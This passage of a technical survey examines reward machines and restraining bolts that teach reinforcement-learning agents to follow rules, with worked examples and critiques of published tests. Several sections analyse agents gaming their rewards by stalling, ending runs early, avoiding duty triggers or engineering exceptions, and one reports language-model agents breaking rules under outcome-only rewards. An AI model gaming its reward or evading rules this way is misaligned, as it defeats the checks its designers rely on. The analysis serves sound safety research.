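| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
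| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in 11 environments, though in four of these by less than 2 percentage points. It did worse by about 3 points in Frozen Lake, although Adalat and Belardinelli write that it consistently matches or outperforms the Boolean monitor. A likely reason, which they mention, is that in small grid worlds the straight-line distance to the goal ignores obstacles and can lead the agent the wrong way. The environment's own reward did better than the quantitative monitor in nine cases and clearly worse only in Mountain Car and Sokoban.

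The measure of success may also favour the quantitative monitor. In Cartpole, for example, the measure is the average of the two quantities that this monitor uses as labels. Because the monitors replaced the environment's reward, the experiment tested how well agents learn a task from a formula, not whether they would follow a rule that conflicts with their task.

Partial credit can weaken a rule in such a conflict. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 points per step for having brought a guest's coffee almost to the table and 1 point per step for having delivered it. If completing the delivery reduces its other rewards by 0.2 points per step, the robot earns more by stopping short. A Boolean monitor would give it nothing for the near miss and the full point for the delivery, so the robot would deliver the coffee.

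The theory also has a gap. The monitor keeps the highest and lowest values so far in registers, and the reward depends on them. The product that Adalat and Belardinelli define for the learner includes the monitor's finite state but not its registers. Two runs can therefore reach the same product state with different register values and get different rewards for the same step. The paper's theorem that the agent needs no further memory requires the registers to be part of the state.

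### Counting, clocks and continuous signals

A finite automaton can check that a robot has returned as many glasses as it took only if the number of glasses is limited. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses monitors that can count and store data. In its test, an agent on a grid reads a number N and must then visit the letters B and C once and the letter D N times. The agent learned the task for every N tested, up to 10. The comparison method, a machine with counters, failed above 3 because its designers had to define each possible input in advance and had defined them only up to 3.

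These monitors also give a bonus whenever their state changes, which Donnelly and colleagues describe as an automated form of reward shaping. The bonus isn't a difference of potentials, so it can change the best policy. Under a rule that requires a new knock before each opening of a door, the automaton alternates between *waiting* and *free*. A robot that received a bonus for each change could keep knocking and opening the door to collect more bonuses, much like the agent on the bicycle. The grid task avoids this problem because its monitor never returns to an earlier state. Agents learned that task in about the same time with or without the bonus, but agents that couldn't see the monitor's state failed to learn it reliably.

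*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines to handle rules such as "pick up the passenger within 14 minutes", and lets the agent choose how long to wait before each action. The clock readings become part of the state. With whole-number times and a longest deadline of 14, one clock multiplies the number of states by up to 16, because it has 15 values from 0 to 14 and one more for any later time. A timed reward machine supplies the agent's entire reward, so it sets the goal.

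With continuous time, there may not be a best policy. In one example from Roy and colleagues, the agent gets the full rewards only if it waits for more than zero but less than one unit of time before its first move, and it loses 1 point per unit waited. With γ = 0.9, waiting 0.1 units gives a return of about 11.13. Shorter waits bring the return closer to 11.3 but never reach it, because not waiting breaks the rule. If the agent can only wait for whole units, it can't get a positive return. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies that come within a chosen margin of the optimal value.

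In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) deal with rules about measured quantities and real time. In their tests, a cart, robot arm or robot hand had to move beyond position 3 and later beyond −3. After each visit, it had to return to the middle within 30 steps, and it could never go past 6 in either direction. They removed the environments' own rewards, so here too the reward machine set the goal. In all five environments, agents with the machine learned to satisfy the rule always or nearly always. Agents that instead had a record of past observations or a neural network with memory did much worse once the rule included the 30-step limit. But these agents also trained on a different reward, a running score of how strongly they satisfied the rule, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the machine's memory from the effect of its reward.

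Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the rule with probability 1. Their proof requires the automaton to be in an accepting state at every step. For a rule like "visit one place and then another", the automaton normally isn't in an accepting state until the agent has made both visits, so even a perfect policy has an expected return below 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

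## Tests in Breakout, a cocktail party and Minecraft

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues tested their restraining bolt in four simulated domains. Their 2018 paper, *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals*, used the video game Breakout, a children's game called Sapientino, and a crafting game modelled on Minecraft. The version published in 2019 added the cocktail party.

| Domain | Agent | Rule or task | Training time | Full score |
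|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | moves and fires | clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes | all columns |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | only moves | clear the columns from left to right | 1 hour | all columns |
| Sapientino | drives in four directions | visit two cells of each colour, colour by colour | 3 minutes | 14 cells |
| Sapientino | turns and drives | visit three cells of each colour, colour by colour | 1 hour | 21 cells |
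| Cocktail party | serves two guests | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | about 1 minute | 4 deliveries |
| Minecraft | drives in four directions | ten crafting tasks | 5 minutes | 10 tasks |
| Minecraft | turns and drives | ten crafting tasks | 15 minutes | 10 tasks |

De Giacomo and colleagues report that the agents learned what the formulas required in every domain.

### Breakout and Sapientino

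In Breakout, the agent's own reward came from hitting bricks. The rule required it to finish clearing the columns in order from left to right. It could hit bricks further right early, as long as it left at least one in each of those columns. The automaton only has to count the columns cleared in order, so a wall of six columns needs eight states: one for each count from zero to six, and one for *broken*.

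An agent that can fire can comply easily by standing under the leftmost column, shooting until the automaton's state changes, and moving on to the next column. An agent that can only move has to aim the ball with its paddle, which probably explains why it got twelve times as much training for a smaller wall.

Sapientino teaches children aged five to eight to program a small robot. The robot drives around a grid of 5 × 7 cells and beeps to mark a visit. In the test, 21 of the cells were coloured, three in each of seven colours. The robot received its position, and its heading if it had to turn, but not the colours of the cells.

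The formula in the 2018 preprint is weaker than the intended rule. If red comes first, the robot should beep on two different red cells before it goes on to the next colour. The last part of the formula requires only that, for at least one of the three red cells, every beep there is followed by a beep on another red cell. A red cell where the robot never beeps meets this condition automatically, so the robot could beep on one red cell and move on. Requiring the condition for all three cells would not help, because the robot would then need a fourth red cell after the third, and no run could satisfy the formula. The reported score of 14 suggests that the program checked the intended rule and that only the printed formula is wrong.

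In the harder Sapientino game, the bolt gives its main reward only after 21 correct beeps. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore added potential-based shaping, described in the preprint, so that each correct beep earns some reward immediately. They report no runs without this shaping, so the tests don't show how much the agents would learn from the main reward alone.

### Two guests and four deliveries

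The party test used a simplified simulator of a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The robot had a map and the locations of the seated guests, two kinds of drinks and two kinds of snacks. It earned its own reward for completing a delivery. Without the bolt, it would learn to take one item to any guest by the shortest path.

De Giacomo and colleagues report that after about a minute of simulation, the robot had learned a policy that satisfied the rule. The score of 4 means that each guest received one drink and one snack. It counts deliveries and does not separately measure whether the robot obeyed the ban on alcohol for minors.

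The test was also small. As calculated earlier, the automaton for two guests needs only 17 states, while one for ten guests needs over a million. The ban on alcohol adds no states, because an illegal drink can send the automaton straight to *broken*. The minute of training is therefore weak evidence of how long a robot would need to learn the same rule for a large party.

### Why breaking the rule didn't pay

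In the 2018 tests, a training run ended when the agent satisfied the formula, could no longer satisfy it, or reached a maximum number of actions. An agent that broke the rule therefore lost the bolt's reward and any task reward it could have earned later in the run.

In Breakout, the agent breaks the rule if it finishes a column while bricks remain in a column further left. The run then ends with those bricks still on the wall. An agent that follows the rule can hit every brick, so following the rule also helps it earn its own reward.

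The same would hold at the party if its training runs ended in the same way. Suppose every delivery is worth 1 point and a robot that follows the rule makes four deliveries. If the robot instead makes three correct deliveries and then brings Ana a second drink, it also gets 4 points, and its run ends there. It can't get more points from deliveries by breaking the rule, even if the bolt gives no reward. At a real party, the robot could keep serving after the violation and collect more reward.

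Ending runs early is a reasonable way to save training time, but it removes much of the conflict between the task and the rule. These tests therefore give little evidence about whether the bolt's rewards could outweigh a substantial task reward for breaking a rule.

### Success within a chosen time limit

De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy that achieved the goal. The successes therefore show that such policies can be learned, but not how reliably an agent would learn one within a limit fixed in advance. The times are hard to compare with other work because they were measured in minutes, using unoptimised Python code. The number of steps an agent needs would be more informative, since it doesn't depend on the computer's speed.

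The tests also didn't compare the bolt with another method. One useful comparison would be to train an agent on the same rewards but hide the automaton's state from it, which would show how much the added memory helps in each domain. Another would be to replace the reward for compliance with a penalty for violations.

They also don't report how often the agents broke the rules. The scores come from runs without random exploration, but during training the agents took a random action about a fifth of the time. Suppose a Sapientino robot already has a perfect policy and spends 40 steps driving between cells. If one in five random actions is a beep, the chance of a stray beep is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per step. The chance of getting through all 40 steps without one is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%. The robot would break the rule in roughly four out of five training runs, even though its score without exploration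 would be perfect.

### Minecraft as a flat grid

De Giacomo and colleagues mention the Minecraft test in the 2019 version but leave out its results. The 2018 preprint contains learning curves for both agents, which they included again in their 2020 summary. According to both papers, the agents learned all ten tasks.

The "Minecraft" environment is a two-dimensional grid, not the three-dimensional commercial game. De Giacomo and colleagues credit it to Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) in their paper on merging automata. Elsewhere they credit Toro Icarte and colleagues, who used a similar grid in 2018 to teach an agent several tasks written in temporal logic.

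WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a web page from De Giacomo's research group, gives the rules of one version of the Minecraft test. The grid has three resources (wood, grass and iron) and three tools (a toolshed, a workbench and a factory). The agent can turn, drive, get a resource or use a tool, and it observes only its position and heading. It loses 0.01 points per step, and 1 point if it tries to leave the grid or to get or use something in the wrong place. One task is to get iron, then get wood, then use the factory, with no other get or use action in between.

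De Giacomo and colleagues reused their Sapientino agent for this domain to show that a designer can attach a new bolt without redesigning the learner. They kept the learning algorithm and the description of the agent's state, and changed the actions, the labels and the automata. The result supports their claim, but it doesn't show that skills from one game carry over to another, because the agent still had to learn the new tasks through training.

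### Learning the rule from examples

*Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a 2020 follow-up by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, uses the same three games. This time, the learner's bolt used an automaton that a program had inferred from good and bad runs by an "expert" with an easier version of the game. In Breakout, the expert shot the bricks, while the learner had to use the ball. In Minecraft, the expert could jump directly to any resource or tool, while the learner had to drive there.

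The program built an automaton that accepted all the good examples and rejected all the bad ones. During construction, it treated any run that wasn't among the bad examples as acceptable. If the examples for the task "iron, wood, factory" never included an agent that picked up grass between the iron and the wood, the automaton might accept that extra step, although the rule forbids it. This default is risky for safety rules, because the most dangerous behaviour may be the least likely to appear in the examples.

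De Giacomo and colleagues checked the learned policies against the original formulas and report success in all three games. They give no figures and say only that the results were similar to those of the earlier tests.

### Learning the labels from images

In all these tests, the bolt received correct labels. With DeepDFA, the method of Umili and colleagues (2026), the agent has an automaton for its task but must instead learn which observations correspond to which labels. The agent moves around a Minecraft-like grid with items such as a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. It observes its coordinates in one version and a 64 × 64 pixel image in the other.

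A neural network estimates the probability of each label, and DeepDFA uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each automaton state. If the automaton is in its starting state and the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to "gem" and 0.2 to "empty cell", the automaton moves to *gem found* with probability 0.8 and stays in its starting state with probability 0.2. The agent chooses its action based on the state probabilities and its current observation. Training adjusts the network so that the rewards predicted by the automaton match those the agent received.

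Umili and colleagues compared DeepDFA with a reward machine that had the correct labels from the start, and with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory but had neither the automaton nor the labels. Some tasks required the agent to visit items, in any order or a fixed order. Others also had forbidden items. With "dense" rewards, the agent received a signal for each step towards an accepting state. With "sparse" rewards, it received one only for completing the task or making it impossible to complete.

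The returns were scaled to run from 0 to 100 for tasks without forbidden items and from −100 to 100 for tasks with them. Each method had ten runs in each setting.

| Rewards | Tasks | Reward machine with correct labels | DeepDFA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | both types | 100 | close to 100 in most cases | lower |
| Sparse | visit items | about 70–80, then falling | lower | slightly below DeepDFA |
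| Sparse | visit items and avoid others | about 0 | about 0 | lower |

The agents in the last row have a return of 0 because they learned to avoid the forbidden items but never reached the required ones. They would look perfect if judged only by their violation rate, so a test of rule-following also has to measure task performance.

Sparse rewards caused trouble even for the reward machine with correct labels. Umili and colleagues explain that an agent acting at random rarely completes the sequence and so rarely receives the reward. This suggests that shaping may also have mattered a lot in the restraining bolt's tests, although those used a different learning algorithm and different tasks.

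Dense rewards don't always contain enough information to identify the labels. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. The automaton has eight states, one for each combination of visited items, but the dense rewards depend only on how many items the agent has visited. If the network swaps the labels "pickaxe" and "lava", its predicted rewards stay the same, so training can't correct the mistake. The swap is harmless in this task, but if a designer reused the network for a rule against touching lava, the agent would avoid the pickaxe and walk into the lava.

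In these experiments, avoiding forbidden items was part of the agent's only goal. As in Breakout, the agent had no competing reward for breaking the rule.

### Rules in the full game

The Minecraft results above all come from a flat grid, not the three-dimensional game. Researchers can train agents in that game through MineRL, a software package that lets a program play it. The agent controls its character through switches for actions such as moving right, sneaking and sprinting. In one task, it has to reach a diamond block. MineRL's *General Information* describes reaching it as a "basic primitive" of many other tasks. On the flat grid, an agent can reach any item with a short series of moves and turns.

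A restraining bolt could work in the full game if it had a source of labels. For a rule against harming villagers, the monitor would need a label for each time the agent hits one. The game's own records could provide that label even if the agent's only input is the screen.

The BASALT competition, which began in 2021 and uses MineRL, included building tasks with an instruction not to harm the village. Human judges compared recordings of the agents' play and considered this instruction along with other factors, so an agent could damage the village and still win a comparison by building a better house. To measure compliance separately, the organisers would have to count the damaged buildings and injured villagers in each run.

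## Rewarding compliance or punishing violation

In the published tests of De Giacomo and colleagues' restraining bolt, a run ended as soon as the agent satisfied the rule, so the bolt could reward the agent only once. But many norms, such as a car's duty to stop for pedestrians, are never finally satisfied, and the bolt would keep rewarding the agent for as long as the run lasts. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, argue that such rewards can make an agent stall, and that sometimes no reward will make it both obey and do its job. They propose punishing violations instead.

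### Paid for idle steps

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most norms are conditional: when β holds, α is obligatory. The matching compliance specification, a formula that is true of exactly those traces that comply with the norm, is □(β → α).
2. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its condition is false. As long as β never holds, the automaton stays in an accepting state, whatever the agent does.
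3. The bolt pays r points on every step that ends in an accepting state, so it also pays on steps when the norm doesn't apply.
4. The agent has some control over how long a run lasts.
5. A large r therefore makes it worthwhile to prolong the run, while a small r doesn't make up for what the agent could gain by breaking the rule. In some environments, every r is too large or too small.

*Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (Robohub, 2025), an article on multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) by two members of Neufeld's team, describes a car rewarded for following the rule "If there are pedestrians at the crossing, the car stops." The rule is satisfied even on an empty road, so the car earns points for driving around where nobody walks. In their own experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles to collect such rewards, though they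 don't report how often.

### The merchant's three options

They prove the last step with a grid game introduced in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022). A merchant collects ore from rocks and wood from trees and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over the cargo, or try to escape, which always fails.

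In a small version of the game, the merchant starts in a dangerous area. After fighting its way out, it passes a rock at step 2 and a tree at step 4, and reaches the market at step 10. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering one. The rule forbids cutting wood, □(at_tree → ¬extract), and the bolt pays r per step. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

- Obey (take only the ore): V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
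- Ignore the rule (take both): V₂ = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴
- Stall (try to escape 15 times, until injuries end the run at a cost of 50 points): V₃ = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obeying beats ignoring the rule if

V₁ − V₂ = rγ⁴ − 50γ⁴ − 100γ¹⁰ > 0, which means r > 50 + 100γ⁶.

Obeying beats stalling if

V₁ − V₃ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ − r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴) > 0, which means r < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴).

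With γ = 0.9, r would have to be above 103.1 and below 60.0, which is impossible.

However, V₂ mistakenly deducts the bolt's payment for only one step. The automaton for "never cut wood" stays in *broken* after the first cut, so the merchant would lose the payment on all six steps from step 4 to step 9. The lower limit then drops to 103.1 / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵), or about 22.0, and any payment between 22 and 60 seems to work.

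The conclusion still holds, because the merchant can also stall for a while and then obey. One failed escape earns r and delays everything else by a step, so stalling once and then obeying returns r + γV₁, which is more than V₁ whenever r is above about 21.6. The table shows the returns for r = 40.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Obey at once | 335.9 |
| Cut wood and lose all later payments | 280.6 |
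| Stall until the run ends | 307.3 |
| One failed escape, then obey | 342.3 |
| Fourteen failed escapes, then obey | 385.3 |

A compliance reward below 22.0 makes the merchant cut wood, and one above 21.6 makes it dawdle, so no reward makes it obey at once. The two thresholds are close, so a reward might work on a slightly different map. Changing γ can also help. With γ = 0.8, any compliance reward between about 21 and 79 makes obeying at once the best of these policies. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned γ for the agent's main task.

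Another solution is to give a single reward at the end of a run without violations. If the merchant received this reward on delivery, any amount above about 194 would make it obey, and stalling would only delay the reward. But once the merchant has cut one tree, this reward gives it no reason to spare the rest.

### Charging for violations

Giving an agent a reward of r on every step without a violation is equivalent to giving it r on every step and subtracting r for each violation. Over a run of T steps, the constant reward adds up to r(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹), which depends only on the length of the run. This doesn't affect which policy is best if all runs have the same length, but it encourages the agent to prolong the run if it can influence the length.

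The normative restraining bolt punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance. It consists of pairs (ψᵢ, −rᵢ), where ψᵢ is a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm, and rᵢ is the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily leads to a sanction.

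On the small map, the merchant now obeys at any penalty for cutting wood above 103.1, with no upper limit. Without the bolt's rewards, stalling until the run ends is worth −10.3 points, compared with 75.4 for obeying.

A designer can get a violation specification by negating the compliance specification. For an immediate duty, such as stopping whenever there are pedestrians, □(β → α) becomes ◇(β ∧ ¬α). For the rules described earlier, the violation formula is ◇(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬condition)) for maintenance and ◇(trigger ∧ (¬done U deadline)) for achievement. Under the last formula, an agent violates the rule unless it finishes before the step when the deadline arrives, so a robot that hands over the water just as the guest leaves is too late.

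Once a formula of the form ◇(…) becomes true, it stays true. The bolt would therefore give the agent the same penalty on every later step, whether or not it committed another violation. To prevent this, Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation. For immediate and achievement duties, it returns to its starting state. For maintenance duties, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty still applies. A robot that tilts its tray for three steps receives three penalties, then none once it holds the tray level again.

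Resetting also saves memory. The automaton for an immediate duty normally has two states, *unbroken* and *broken*. With resetting, it never stays in *broken*, so one state is enough and the rule doesn't enlarge the learning problem.

### Permissions, wood and sunset

Some norms have exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues represent a permission as a reward that cancels the penalty. In their wood-cutting case, the bolt contains two pairs:

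- (◇(at_tree ∧ extract), −100), which forbids cutting wood
- (◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood), +100), which permits it if the merchant has no wood yet

The merchant loses 100 points for the first piece of wood but gets them back through the permission, then loses 100 for a second piece. After 5,000 training episodes, it cut wood exactly once on its way to the market. The permission's reward has to match the penalty, because a reward of 110 would give the merchant a net gain of 10 points for using the permission.

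The 2022 paper had tried a similar rule with a single formula that used the labels of states but not actions. To forbid cutting, the researchers had to describe it by its effect: the merchant is in a cell with a tree and, at the next step, in a cell with cut wood. But walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already has cut wood also fits this description, so the formula would forbid that too. The 2024 bolt avoids this problem because its automata also read the agent's actions.

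The sunset case tests an achievement duty. Once the merchant is at home, it must visit the market before sunset or lose 50 points. The merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. Since the bolt penalizes a missed deadline only once, a merchant that is already late gains nothing from this rule by hurrying. A designer who cares how late the merchant arrives would need another rule.

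### Duties that arise from a violation

Such a further rule would be a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only after the agent has violated another. Philosophers often discuss the example of the "gentle murder", in which you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to kill gently. According to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), Article 20 of the act contains a legal example, a duty to take corrective action after a violation.

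In the merchant's "pacifist" case, the main duty is to stay out of dangerous areas. If the merchant enters one and bandits attack, it must give up its cargo. It may seem natural to join the two duties in one formula:

□¬at_danger ∧ □((at_danger ∧ attack) → unload)

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues proved that the second half of such a formula is redundant. If the merchant never enters a dangerous area, the second half is automatically true. If it enters one, the first half is false, which makes the whole formula false whether or not the merchant gives up its cargo. An agent that learns only from whether this formula is true therefore has no reason to prefer surrendering to fighting.

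They also considered a weaker standard, under which a violation is acceptable if the agent then fulfils the duty that arises from it. This makes the main duty redundant instead, because entering a dangerous area and surrendering is as good as staying out. In the gentle murder case, this standard would permit murder as long as it is gentle.

On the 2022 map, every route to the market crosses a dangerous area, so the merchant could never leave home under the strict formula. Under the weaker one, the merchant's best route went through two dangerous areas, although it could have avoided the second. The researchers worked out these routes by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas wasn't ready. A supervisor that filtered the merchant's actions did produce the intended behaviour.

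The normative restraining bolt gives each duty its own penalty, 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not giving up the cargo when attacked. The table assumes the merchant spends one step in the area.

| Behaviour | Joint formula | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | true | 0 |
| Enters and gives up the cargo | false | −5 |
| Enters and fights | false | −125 |

In the 2024 test, the merchant gave up its cargo in the first area, which it couldn't avoid, and went around the second, although the dangerous route offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that it wouldn't have avoided the second area without resetting, since the bolt would have penalized it whether or not it entered. They found the penalties by trial and error. A method they published in 2025 computed the smallest sufficient penalties as 2.9 and 67.7.

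All three 2024 cases show that the bolt can express these duties and that an agent can learn them. Each result is a single route through a small, deterministic game, so the cases are weak evidence of how reliably an agent learns them.

### Ways around a penalty

An agent penalized at every step may try to end the run early, while one rewarded at every step may try to prolong it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects in agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. Agents whose rewards were always positive failed every task and kept going until time ran out. Agents whose rewards were always negative did well when completing the task was the only way to end a run. In a task that could also end in other ways, their runs were shorter than those of agents with neutral rewards, but they succeeded less often.

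A normative restraining bolt is less exposed to this problem because a run without violations brings no penalty, but the problem can still arise when the agent can't avoid violations. Suppose a robot needs 20 more steps to finish a job worth 30 points, and every step wakes a sleeping guest, at a penalty of 2 points. Finishing the job brings 30 − 40 = −10 points, and switching itself off brings 0. The size of the penalty decides the outcome here, since the robot would finish the job if the penalty were below 1.5 points. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes two remedies for early endings, a penalty for ending the run and a bonus for every step that continues it. For a rule-following agent, the bonus would again reward every step and give the agent a reason to stall.

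An agent can also escape an achievement duty by ending the run before the deadline, as in the Pac-Man game that ends at 60 points. No penalty, however large, can prevent this, because the bolt never applies it. The designer has to change the formula so that the end of the run also counts as the deadline.

Stalling can also persist after the repair. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan report in their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, that a merchant whose only norm was to avoid danger circled near its home until time ran out, because every way to the market led through danger and the penalty outweighed the profit. In the pacifist tests, the researchers had prevented this by forcing the merchant to keep moving towards the market. A smaller penalty or an exception for unavoidable danger would also get it moving.

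Other agents may avoid the situation that triggers a duty. Suppose a robot waiter must bring water to any guest who asks. It gains 3 points for entering the dining room, loses 5 for the time spent fetching water, and loses 10 for ignoring a request. If a guest is sure to ask, the waiter gets −2 for serving, −7 for refusing and 0 for staying in the kitchen. Raising the penalty to 100 makes refusing worse but doesn't change the score for staying in the kitchen. The designer needs to add a duty with a trigger that the waiter can't control, such as visiting every table once an hour.

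Sometimes the designer wants the agent to avoid the trigger, as when the merchant stays away from bandits. Penalties also don't always make agents passive. In *RLVP* (2026), language-model agents learned system-administration and customer-service tasks under rules such as checking a precondition before acting. Agents rewarded only for results broke the rules in nearly every episode. With added penalties, violations fell to almost zero, and the agents still solved most tasks and took about as many actions as before. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that agents trained with a penalty for runs containing a violation committed fewer profitable violations than before this training and did more permitted work. But its tasks could always be completed within the rules, whereas the waiter and the merchant must either break a rule or accept a loss.

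Exceptions offer a similar loophole. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term "norm avoidance" for agents that bring about an exception in order to use it. In one example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earns points, Pac-Man has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts. In another, a tram may break the speed limit only when it is late, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds.

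Under a normative restraining bolt, the penalty and the permission cancel out in these cases, and doubling both has no effect. The formula has to distinguish an exception the agent caused from one it merely encountered. Alcaraz used six small problems to test three methods that track this difference. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one problem, and the best method did so in all six. The problems were built around Alcaraz's own definition of norm avoidance, so the results show that the best method fits that definition, but not how it would handle loopholes the definition misses.

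Finally, an agent may break a rule and accept the penalty if the violation earns enough reward. On the small map, a penalty of 110 stops the merchant from cutting wood. If the reward for delivering wood doubles to 200, cutting a tree is worth 50 + 200γ⁶, or about 156 points, and the merchant cuts it despite the penalty. The formula detects this violation correctly, so only a larger penalty would help, and to set it the designer has to know how much the agent could gain. For some rules, letting the agent make this trade-off may be acceptable or even desirable. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes a version of the bolt that permits a violation when the values behind the norm justify it.

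## Conflicting rules and the size of penalties, tested in Pac-Man

When two rules conflict, the size of each penalty helps determine which one the agent breaks. Researchers first chose the penalties for the normative restraining bolt by trial and error. Trial and error gets harder with every added rule, since a penalty that works on its own may be too small or too large relative to the others. They have since tried computing penalties from a ranking of the rules, and training many agents to see which penalties work best.

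### The smallest penalty that works

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute a sufficient penalty for a single moral value. In its example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent earns task points for arriving quickly. A separate ethical reward subtracts 1 for hitting the passer-by and adds 1 for using the bin. The designer multiplies the ethical reward by a weight w and adds the result to the task points.

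| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Total, w = 3 | Total, w = 6 | Total, w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish anywhere | 4.67 | −0.50 | 3.17 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Never hit anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.79 | 2.15 | 2.39 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.31 | 2.03 | 2.51 |

The bin policy beats the middle one when 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, so w has to be above 7.

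These three policies make up the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one weight, so the designer can ignore all others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the problem is finite and the agent can behave ethically. A less ethical policy may have a higher task value, but that advantage is fixed, while its ethical disadvantage grows with w. Each such policy therefore scores lower than the ethical one once w is large enough, and the largest weight needed for any of them is sufficient for all.

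### Penalties from a ranking of norms

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues extended this method to several norms that may conflict. Their ordered normative restraining bolt contains a violation formula for each norm and a ranking of the norms, but no penalties. The penalties come from a calculation before training:

1. Each norm becomes a separate objective, which gives −1 for every violation and 0 otherwise. The agent's own task is a further objective.
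2. A program computes the convex hull. It works like value iteration, a standard way to compute the best return from each state, but it keeps a set of possible values for every state, with one number per objective.
3. From the hull, the program selects the policy that fits the ranking. This policy has the fewest violations of the top norm. Among the policies that tie on that norm, it has the fewest violations of the second, and so on. The agent's own task comes last. This is a lexicographic ordering, in which no gain on a lower norm can justify any loss on a higher one.
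4. A linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints, finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one.

If V(π) is the expected task return of policy π and Cᵢ(π) is its expected number of violations of norm i, the last step minimises r₁ + … + r_N subject to

V(π\*) − Σ rᵢCᵢ(π\*) ≥ V(π) − Σ rᵢCᵢ(π) + ε

for every other policy π on the hull. Here π\* is the selected policy and ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. The agent then trains with these penalties in the usual way.

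In one test, the merchant's first duty was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The computed penalties were 15.5 points for missing the deadline and 57.5 for being in danger. As in the pacifist test, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, and went around the second.

The size of a penalty is a poor indicator of its norm's rank. Here the higher-ranked norm, meeting the deadline, has the smaller penalty. The 57.5-point penalty has to outweigh the extra resources in the second dangerous area. The merchant already earns something by going to market, so the penalty for missing the deadline only has to make up the difference between those earnings and 57.5 points.

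### What the calculation guarantees

If the norms don't conflict, one policy can minimise the violations of all of them. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for every norm. If the norms conflict, at least one policy still respects their ranking, and so does any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties.

Both guarantees concern optimal policies, so they don't cover violations during training or by an agent that hasn't finished learning. They also apply the usual discount to future violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation now counts as 1, while two violations 20 and 21 steps from now count as 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23. A policy that breaks a norm twice later on can therefore rank above one that breaks it once at the start.

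The agent can learn by trial and error, but value iteration requires the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. The designer must therefore have a model of the environment before training starts.

Separate objectives let the designer switch norms on and off. The agent keeps a table of Q-values for each norm, and to choose an action it multiplies the values by the penalties and adds them up. To suspend a norm, the designer leaves its table out of the sum. The linear program may have to run again, but the hull stays the same. In a test, a ban on cutting wood applied from the start, and a permission to cut one piece came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second, and left the rest alone.

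This shortcut doesn't always produce the best policy for the new set of norms, because the Q-values are calculated as if the agent will return to its old policy after the next action. If the designer lifts a ban on cutting wood, the merchant will cut a tree it passes. But it may not walk two cells off its route to reach another tree, because under the old policy it would turn back without cutting anything. It would have to train again to learn the detour.

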